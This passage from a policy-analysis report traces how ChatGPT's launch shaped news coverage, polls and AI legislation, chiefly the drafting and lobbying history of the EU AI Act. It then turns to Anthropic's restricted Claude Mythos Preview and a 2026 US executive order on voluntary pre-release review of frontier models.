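The series that runs furthest past the launch comes from the research services of the European Commission and the European Parliament. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 293,729 articles from mainstream news sites around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. There were fewer than 1,000 a month throughout 2022, and by June 2023 the volume had grown twelvefold. An algorithm grouped the articles in the busiest months by subject:

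| Busy month | Some of the main subjects |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | ChatGPT; Microsoft's investment in OpenAI; the Davos meeting |
| March 2023 | GPT-4; a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could automate 300 million jobs |
| May 2023 | The G7 and Japan on regulation; Nvidia's share price; Google's AI search |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board firing Sam Altman and taking him back; ChatGPT's first anniversary |
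| January 2024 | Predictions for the year; AI in Samsung phones; a World Health Organization warning |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o; Google's AI search; the EU's adoption of its AI law |

Several of these months included a big launch, but no new frontier model was among the main subjects of coverage in January 2024, which the researchers single out as a pronounced peak. By then business and technology reporters covered AI regularly and could write about forecasts and share prices when there was no major launch.

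By March 2025 the volume of coverage had nearly halved, but it was probably still several times higher than in 2022. The decline fits the idea that launches draw less attention once they become routine. Changing vocabulary may explain part of both the rise and the decline, because the researchers searched mainly for versions of the phrase "generative AI". Few journalists had used that phrase before ChatGPT, and some may since have returned to writing just "AI".

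These two larger studies found less alarm than Ryazanov and his co-authors did. Xian and colleagues classed 66% of articles as neutral and 28% as positive, and Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues classed less than 30% of mainstream articles as negative. The findings are compatible, because warnings can become more common even while most of the news consists of cheerful business stories. The software that Xian's team used to judge tone was trained on tweets, so it may have misread some news articles.

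### Who joined the debate in Sweden

News counts measure the amount of coverage but don't identify who was arguing. In the Swedish opinion articles that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, academics were the largest group of authors. The search found 318 articles that mentioned AI, but only 74 were really about it.

Three readers, with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 articles between them. They recorded whether each article's core argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete, present problem), a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence) or neither. Short-term risk was the subject of 31 articles and long-term risk of 11, while 32 concerned neither. One short-term article argued that police facial recognition was unreliable because of racial bias in its training data. A long-term one accused leading AI companies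 of playing Russian roulette.

The number of articles rose markedly from January 2023, and most of the increase was in articles about short-term risk. ChatGPT may have set off this debate, but academics wrote much of what Swedes read in it, and they disagreed with one another. Academics wrote eight of the eleven articles about long-term risk, and a single mathematician wrote four of them. None of the computer scientists or politicians wrote about long-term risk.

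The study can't support much more than that. With only 74 articles, one prolific author can change the results. Only one person apparently coded each article, so there is no measure of how often two coders would have agreed. The published breakdown by type of author contains an arithmetic error, listing 14 articles by politicians but giving a risk category to only 12. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, though a colleague coded those.

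Bruinsma's team also did not project the pre-launch trend forward. They plotted the running total of articles, which keeps rising even when coverage declines, so their chart is a poor guide to whether interest lasted.

### Whose concerns the coverage carried

Coverage of a product can grow without giving more room to the people the product affects. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025) tested this for AI art in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*. They split 125 documents from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts, legal filings and research papers, into 1,736 passages. A language model placed the passages on a map where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the researchers divided the map into 20 topics. They then turned survey answers from 252 American artists into short statements and placed those on the same map.

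Two of the 20 topics contained 94.9% of the artists' statements. Fifteen topics, which made up 58% of the public discussion, contained none, including topics about copyright and legal protection for artists. The artists had 24 combinations of views on who should own AI-generated work, and all 24 fell under one topic, which the researchers labelled as being about authenticity and human creativity. According to the study, people debating AI and art talk about artists without addressing their specific demands, such as a share of revenue.

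The method may exaggerate this because the researchers wrote the statements from fixed templates, so answers to the same question share most of their wording and would tend to land close together anyway. When they tested 38 answers in the artists' own words, 84% landed in the same region as the matching template, which partly answers this objection. Another limitation is that the documents came from the first page of Google results.

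The study does not compare the volume of discussion before and after a launch, so it can't show that DALL-E or any other product put AI art on the agenda. It does suggest that a count of articles would miss differences in what is being debated. Bachrach and Baratz would have recognised whether machines can be creative as a safe issue, because debating it costs a developer nothing, unlike a debate about paying artists for training data, which could prove very expensive.

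### Parliaments and regulators

Legislators were talking about AI well before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries. Mentions rose 21.3%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and had grown more than ninefold since 2016. Those figures imply average growth of at least 33% a year between 2016 and 2023, faster than in 2024. Growth in legislative attention after ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence by itself that the launch had an effect, because extending the earlier trend would have predicted much of it.

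The break is much sharper in the US Congress. The next year's chapter, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings related to AI in 2017 and 18 in 2022. A straight line through those two figures predicts about 21 for 2023, but 131 people testified. The timing fits ChatGPT's launch, and few other explanations could account for a jump of that size. But the increase can't all be attributed to the launch here either, because a new Congress began in January 2023, with new committee chairs in the House of Representatives, and the pause letter came out in March.

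Congress has stayed interested, with 102 witnesses in 2025. Companies did not take a larger share of the seats when the hearings multiplied. Industry supplied 28% of witnesses in the Congress of 2021–22, 27% in 2023–24 and 37% in 2025. (These figures cover industry as a whole, of which frontier developers are a small part.)

American states have kept passing AI laws. Stanford HAI counted fewer than 10 in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Other trackers define an AI law differently and get somewhat different totals. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 99 laws from 634 bills introduced in 2024, and 144 from 1,208 in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 159 laws for 2025. It also counted 109 passed in 2026 by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date the year before. The slight fall came while the Trump administration was trying to stop states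 from regulating AI, so it doesn't show that legislators were losing interest.

The subjects of state AI legislation have changed, however. Companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, drew the most activity in 2026, with more than 100 bills and 14 new laws. States also passed 28 laws on data centres, many of them about electricity bills or control over new building. Only Illinois was close to passing a new safety law for frontier models. A launch may have helped put AI on state legislatures' agendas in 2023, but three years later they were mostly working on problems that voters experience at home. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed to this change, since a presidential order of December 2025 had identified child safety and data centres as areas where states could still act.

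ChatGPT seems to have changed the terms of debate very little in the European Parliament, which was already considering the Commission's draft AI law. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the narratives about AI in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of their work by the German research institute CAIS, reports that these narratives stayed remarkably stable. Before and after the launch, the documents presented AI as something that governments could control through coordinated rules. This finding concerns framing, so the Parliament could still have discussed AI far more often after the launch.

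The risks that EU institutions discussed may have changed after ChatGPT's release. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) combined computer analysis of language with close reading to study how discussion of risk in EU policy documents and media articles changed around two events, the introduction of the AI Act and the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT. The texts emphasised cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power between regions, education, and risks that arise because so many people use the same systems. That last concern fits a mass-market product better than it fits the specialised systems of earlier years. But the EU was still negotiating the AI Act while ChatGPT spread, so it is hard to say which event made a given risk more prominent.

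The adoption of the AI Act appears to have been a turning point in EU policy documents. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a shift after adoption from broad ethical aims to practical compliance, such as documentation and risk assessment. Attention to AI's environmental impact and the future of work declined. The paper compares documents from before and after the Act, not before and after ChatGPT's launch, so it does not test ChatGPT's influence. It does show that attention to AI can last even as particular AI issues receive less.

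### Opinion polls

The polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries about AI every year since 2022. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, brings the results together:

| Share who agree that products using AI | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make them nervous | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |

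Nervousness about AI rose by 13 percentage points between the first survey and the second, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed near that level through two more years of launches. People also became slightly more convinced of AI's benefits, so opinion did not simply turn against it.

This series has only one survey from before the launch, which is too few to establish an earlier trend and project it forward. The list of countries also changed from year to year, which may have moved the average slightly. Differences between countries are another reason for caution. Nervousness rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, but by only two or three points worldwide. The major products were available in most of these countries, so something more local must have contributed to the rise in India.

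Americans now lean towards more regulation. In a national survey, 41% expected federal AI rules not to go far enough, while 27% expected them to go too far. The first group was larger in every state. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

These answers cover people's feelings and policy preferences, but the public agenda is about which issues they consider most important. McCombs and Shaw measured it in 1968 by asking voters to name the main things the government should concentrate on. None of the eleven statements in the Ipsos series compares AI with prices, health care or crime, and somebody can be nervous about AI but rarely think about it when voting. The polls are good evidence that unease about AI rose around the time of ChatGPT and lasted. They don't show that AI moved up voters' lists of priorities, which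 would put the most pressure on a legislator.

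## ChatGPT and the laws that followed it

Process tracing means following the recorded steps from a suspected cause to its outcome. Researchers first predict which records should exist if the causal claim is true, and check whether the same records would also exist if a rival explanation were true.

The EU AI Act suits this method because many of its drafts are public. The European Commission proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree to it. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes its compromise texts. Once the Council and Parliament had each settled on a position, they negotiated the final version with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. If ChatGPT changed the Act, drafts written after November 2022 should treat general-purpose AI in ways that don't follow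 from the earlier drafts.

### The drafts before the launch

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. European policymakers had decided in 2020 that AI was neither good nor bad in itself and that everything depended on its use, according to a December 2023 report in Deccan Herald. Organisations using AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring, school admissions or police work, would have to meet strict requirements. The proposal contained nothing on the type of AI that later powered ChatGPT. It did cover chatbots, but *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) quotes a passage in which the Commission proposed only minimum transparency duties for them.

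Some experts objected early. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, returned 20 pages of comments on a draft because he thought the list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, during the public consultation. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, recalls that the institute and others warned the Commission that it had no way to deal with models that spanned its high-risk categories.

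The Council's first response was to exempt such systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, then holding the Council presidency, circulated a text about general-purpose AI systems, which can perform widely applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering or translation. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the key passage, under which selling or using such a system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. The duties would fall on whoever put the system to a high-risk use, an arrangement that favoured developers such as OpenAI. Uuk calls this the first hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but he doesn't mention that the proposed treatment was an exemption.

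After taking over the chair, France reversed the policy on 13 May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) deleted the Slovenian article and added three others. A developer whose general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose would have to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation for ten years, and make the system accurate and secure. The developer would check its own compliance. France exempted small and medium-sized companies, as well as any developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

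The Czech Republic, which chaired the Council next, kept the principle but put off the details. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act came into force to consult, study the likely effects, and adopt secondary rules on how the high-risk requirements applied to general-purpose systems. On 25 October, in a letter published by the Future of Life Institute, ten civil-society groups asked for direct obligations on developers (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022). Open Future noted that the general-purpose provisions in the Council's final position were still the same as in the Czech draft of late September.

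Member states' ambassadors approved that position unanimously on 18 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). OpenAI launched ChatGPT twelve days later, and ministers adopted the position on 6 December. The launch therefore can't explain why the Council chose to regulate general-purpose AI.

Opposition to these rules also predates ChatGPT's success. On 30 November, the day ChatGPT launched, the employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) published a statement on the Council's position. The federation objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a risk-based law, according to the copy posted by the Bulgarian Industrial Association.

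OpenAI's earlier releases may still have helped put the issue on the Council's agenda. GPT-3, the company's main text model before ChatGPT, and the image generator DALL-E 2 were available by the summer of 2022, and OpenAI discussed them with EU officials that year.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament's position changed much more after the launch. Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei led its work on the Act. According to Deccan Herald, Tudorache had argued before ChatGPT's release that the law must cover the new models. But Wolff and colleagues quote him telling Reuters in early 2023 that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in any depth. In February, he and Benifei reportedly suggested adding systems like ChatGPT to the Act's high-risk list.

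That suggestion failed, but a different one, a new article on foundation models, became part of the position that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Under the article, developers would have to assess the risks of such a model. They would also have to register it in an EU database before release, according to Inside Privacy, which analysed the version that Parliament's committees had agreed in May. Developers of models that generate text, images, audio or video would also have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

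These duties would apply to the model itself, even if nobody ever used it to screen job applicants. Parliament also wrote them directly into the law, whereas the Council had left the details to the Commission. The Council's general-purpose rules contained nothing on copyright or illegal content, so Parliament's duties on these two subjects are the clearest sign of the launch's influence in the drafts. ChatGPT's users and critics had been arguing about both subjects for months. However, image generators had raised the same copyright question in 2022, and Parliament was writing in the months after GPT-4 and the pause letter. ChatGPT was probably the main cause of the new article, but the drafts don't show how much these other events contributed.

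### The deal and the Code of Practice

In the autumn of 2023, before the fourth trilogue, negotiators still had only descriptions of possible compromises on foundation models, "without concrete drafting proposals", according to the Council of the EU. On 28 November Spain, which by then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

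Spain proposed basic duties for every general-purpose model and stricter ones for models that posed a "systemic risk", meaning they were among the most capable and might do serious harm across the EU. As a rough test, a model would qualify if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it or if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. Developers could follow a code of practice to show that they complied. In a later draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), negotiators exempted models with openly published weights from most of the rules.

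*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the institutions reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. They dropped the term "foundation model" and kept "general-purpose AI model". They also lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of Spain's figure, which brought more models into the stricter tier.

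| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No rules of its own |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft for the Council | Exempt unless somebody puts it to a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French draft for the Council | Many of the high-risk duties, if a high-risk use is possible |
| December 2022 | Council position | High-risk duties, after the Commission decides how they apply |
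| June 2023 | Parliament position | Direct duties for foundation models, with more for generative ones |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all models, stricter ones for systemic risk |

Under the final Act, as Uuk summarises it, developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the last two duties apply to developers of openly licensed models. If a model poses a systemic risk, whether it is open or closed, its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft and hacking.

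Legislators left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped write. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and more than fifteen others signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

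The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the Commission's original proposal, have moved more slowly. In May 2026 the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to simplify some of the Act's rules, according to the Council of the EU. The resulting amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI "nudification" apps, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission never proposed, are therefore enforceable well before the high-risk rules.

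### Three readings of the drafts

Tudorache thinks ChatGPT revealed a "blind spot" in the EU's policymaking. This is a fair description of the Commission's proposal, but not of the Council's work, since the Council had been writing rules for general-purpose AI for more than six months before the launch. The Council's rules had a narrower blind spot. The duties they imposed depended on whether somebody might put a system to a high-risk use, so they did little to address a model that reproduced copyrighted books or explained how to commit a crime. Tudorache's own record suggests that Parliament lacked urgency more than knowledge. Before ChatGPT existed, he had already wanted the law to cover such models, yet weeks after the launch he still expected to leave generative AI for another occasion.

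In a September 2025 interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter of the AI Act, blamed ChatGPT's arrival for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent concludes that legislators added a new section to a nearly finished law. However, the Council had already added such a section before ChatGPT's launch, although negotiators kept little of its approach.

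The drafts do support Mazzini on time pressure at the end. Negotiators had no concrete text in the autumn of 2023 but reached a final deal in December, and one of the definitions in Spain's draft of 28 November was still a placeholder. It's less clear that ChatGPT caused the rush. In November 2022 Parliament's committees planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but they didn't finish until May, so the launch may have slowed them down. The deadline came from the Commission's and Parliament's terms, which were due to end in 2024. The drafts also can't show that haste made the rules worse. Mazzini would have to identify particular provisions and explain how more time would have improved them.

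Uuk argues that critics had spotted the gap by August 2021, and that ChatGPT "made it politically impossible to ignore". His account fits the drafts best, at least for Parliament. It fits the Council less well, since governments there were already paying attention to the gap. Uuk also isn't neutral, because he helped shape the provisions he is defending and his employer gave the warnings that he says were right.

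Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have covered general-purpose AI, because the Council had unanimously agreed on rules that Parliament would have had to negotiate over. A plausible result is something like the Czech text, with duties tied to high-risk uses and the difficult decisions left to the Commission. The Council had already taken up the subject, so ChatGPT did not put it on the agenda there. The launch did raise the subject's priority in Parliament, which is a more modest form of agenda-setting than exposing a blind spot. It had a larger effect on the content of the law: the duties on the models themselves, the copyright rules, and probably the separate tier for the most capable models.

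### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI began lobbying on the Act before it released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents the Commission released under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, a month after France proposed duties for general-purpose systems. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, the employees worried that officials would class such systems as high-risk by default.

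In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper with more specific requests. It argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although others could use it in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people might mistake its output for authentic human work. It wanted to make safety updates quickly, without a long official assessment. It also asked for exceptions within education and employment, so that drafting an exam question or a job description would not count as high-risk. On 31 March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, OpenAI showed officials the chatbot's safety features and stressed the importance of learning by operating.

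In June, Parliament did much of what OpenAI wanted. It left out the amendment on human-like output, did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and chose a separate category for foundation models, which OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo.

OpenAI got what it asked for, but that doesn't show that its paper caused the outcome. It had sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while Parliament wrote the text in question. Five months after the paper, Parliament's lead negotiators were reportedly still considering a high-risk label for ChatGPT, so the paper had not settled the matter. Google and Microsoft were also making similar arguments to the same officials.

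OpenAI's influence on the exception for tools that merely assist a human decision is also uncertain. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said that legislators added an exemption after September 2022 that "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But the Council was already working on something similar. The October 2022 version of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) describes the Czech presidency's adjustments to an existing provision for AI output that is "purely accessory" to a decision. The presidency had presented the earlier version of that provision on 22 September, so OpenAI's paper may have arrived too late to inspire it.

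In public, OpenAI was calling for regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman endorsed licences for the most powerful models before the US Senate. That same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. His support for licences and his objection to the Act don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can want attention for AI's risks and still oppose a particular rule. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted of its own safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum.

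### The campaign by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

The later campaign is better documented. Mistral, a French AI company, was founded in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's launch, and had 22 employees when it set out to change the Act. Aleph Alpha was a somewhat older German developer. Both argued that strict rules would stop Europe from building its own AI industry. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how they won their governments' support.

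Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. As a minister in 2022, he said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant diverging from the United States. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies called the EU's AI Act a threat to competitiveness. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had been able "to say something one week" and hear the state announce a policy based on it the next.

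Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company called for the EU to regulate AI applications but not the models, and the German government adopted that position. In October, officials from France, Germany and Italy met industry representatives. By November, the three governments were asking for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models, according to a headline that Wolff and colleagues cite.

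These steps are good evidence of influence because the company had meetings at which it could make its argument, and a government then repeated that argument. But the government may have had other motives. Ministers had their own reasons to want a national AI champion, and BusinessEurope had made the same case for regulating uses in 2022. The group that reported these steps also opposes corporate lobbying, so it had little incentive to look for other explanations.

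| Who | What they sought | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | No such label, but separate duties for the models |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Rules for applications only | Binding duties for models, fewer than Parliament wanted |
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Self-regulation of foundation models | A voluntary code, as one way to meet binding duties |

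Corporate Europe Observatory considers the outcome a victory for the companies. Negotiators deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations for ordinary models, including checks on fundamental rights, and left mainly transparency rules. In early 2024 the group estimated that GPT-4 was the only model in the stricter tier. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". But the two start-ups had asked for models to be free of any rules, and the Act still imposed some. The open-source exception probably helped Mistral considerably, because it had published the weights of its first model.

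ChatGPT's success also strengthened opposition to the rules it had encouraged. Aleph Alpha and other European start-ups used the excitement to raise money, and in April 2023 an internal memo at Germany's economics ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the media coverage. The government used this attention to promote the industry. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that by the end of the negotiations, the large American companies were lobbying less because Mistral was making their case. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral.

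### Italy, China, the United States and Britain

Italy acted first when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI, at the end of March 2023, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. The authority needed no new law because it already enforced the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Because it relied on that law, the dispute was about privacy and children, and had little to do with the concerns about jobs, cheating and disinformation that newspapers were covering.

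China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. In July, it and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The final measures were milder than the draft and exempted systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public. China had started preparing before ChatGPT launched. It already had rules for recommendation algorithms, and it adopted rules for AI-generated media on 25 November 2022, five days before the launch. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so most Chinese officials can't have learned about it through ordinary use. News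 about the chatbot and the rush by Chinese companies to build their own were evidently enough to prompt the 2023 measures.

In the United States, ChatGPT's launch drew much attention from legislators but led to no comprehensive law. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had given tutorials on AI in Washington for years, usually to a few congressional aides. After ChatGPT, the sessions were packed, according to Deccan Herald. In May 2023 the White House asked Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft safety rules for themselves. Microsoft sent suggestions, and the commerce secretary sent them back and asked for more promises. In July the White House announced voluntary commitments that included outside testing, which most of the companies were already doing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the process "brilliant" because officials had asked companies what they could do and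 then pushed them to do more. A critic could say the process let companies choose the rules. In October President Biden went further with an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Britain's government considered existing laws adequate and chose diplomacy. In November 2023 it brought 28 countries to a summit at Bletchley Park, where the guests included the US vice-president, a Chinese vice-minister and Elon Musk. The countries agreed on a 12-paragraph statement that described AI as potentially transformative and warned of "catastrophic" risks from misuse, and they promised to meet again. Deccan Herald wrote that the talks had produced "a deal to keep talking". Britain also used the summit to launch an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The summit put the dangers of frontier models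 on many governments' agendas at once, but it left each government to decide whether to act on them.

### Why the same launch led to different measures

Kingdon's theory predicts that laws come soonest where a proposal is ready. The US case fits, since Congress had no draft comparable to the AI Act and passed nothing like it. China and the EU both had rules under way, but China's measures took effect about eight months after ChatGPT's launch, while the European Parliament passed the Act more than fifteen months after it. China was probably faster because fewer people had to agree. A few Chinese agencies could issue binding measures on their own. In the EU, 27 governments and a directly elected parliament had to accept the same text, and the longer process also gave Mistral and Aleph Alpha time to find allies.

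Existing powers mattered as much as existing drafts. Italy's regulator could act against OpenAI within four months of ChatGPT's release because it already had a law to apply, and the American president could issue orders without waiting for Congress. Neither response lasted. The Italian ban ended after about four weeks, once OpenAI had made changes. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and needed no vote in Congress because the order had been issued without one. The voluntary commitments never had legal force.

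Comparing five governments can't isolate the effect of their institutions, because the governments also had different interests. China was worried about political speech, Britain wanted a diplomatic role, and the United States was home to the companies concerned. ChatGPT's launch doesn't seem to have given them a common agenda beyond the subject of AI. Each government treated ChatGPT as part of a problem it already had the means or the wish to address.

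China's measures still appear to be in force, although they are called interim. Britain's institute still operates, but the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took the longest of these responses to arrive and have been enforceable since August 2026.

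## A model held back: Claude Mythos and US review before release

ChatGPT reached the policy agenda partly because anyone could use it, but in April 2026 Anthropic got the US government's attention with Claude Mythos, a model it refused to sell to the public.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but the announcement was mostly about its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an attacker break into a system or crash it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at this. Within a few weeks, Mythos had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

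Anthropic described three cases in which developers had already fixed the flaws. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third case, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

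### What Anthropic withheld, and who got access

Anthropic expected other developers to build models with similar skills soon, and feared that some people who got them would not use them safely. It wanted the companies that run important software to find and fix flaws in it first. Through Project Glasswing, it therefore gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

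No one else could use the model. Anthropic also withheld the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the code, so the company can't invent discoveries afterwards. Anthropic hoped to eventually offer models of this class to all its customers, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output.

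Through Glasswing, Anthropic's partners could test its claims on their own code, so outsiders did not have to rely on Anthropic's word alone. The partners included a large bank and the makers of widely used operating systems, whereas the argument over GPT-2 in 2019 had stayed mostly among specialists. Anthropic also said it had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

### From the announcement to an executive order

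On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to make sure that banks were taking precautions against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Bessent and Vice-President JD Vance had questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies about AI security on a call a week earlier.

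By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models. Fortune (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on 6 May that models which might create vulnerabilities should reach the public only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (the FDA is the US medicines regulator). This was a big change for an administration whose stated policy was a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI, a phrase LawAI quotes from an earlier executive order.

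The White House invited company leaders to watch President Trump sign an order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, telephoned the president that morning and passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Frontier developers were divided over the order. According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also pushed against it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they were in favour.

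Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft. Some in the industry had wanted 14. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies one other notable change, which is that the agencies must also consult the commerce secretary.

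### What the order requires

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own cyber defences (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

The section on review before release gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses that test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or permits for new models.

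The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it, which soon mattered to OpenAI.

### The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

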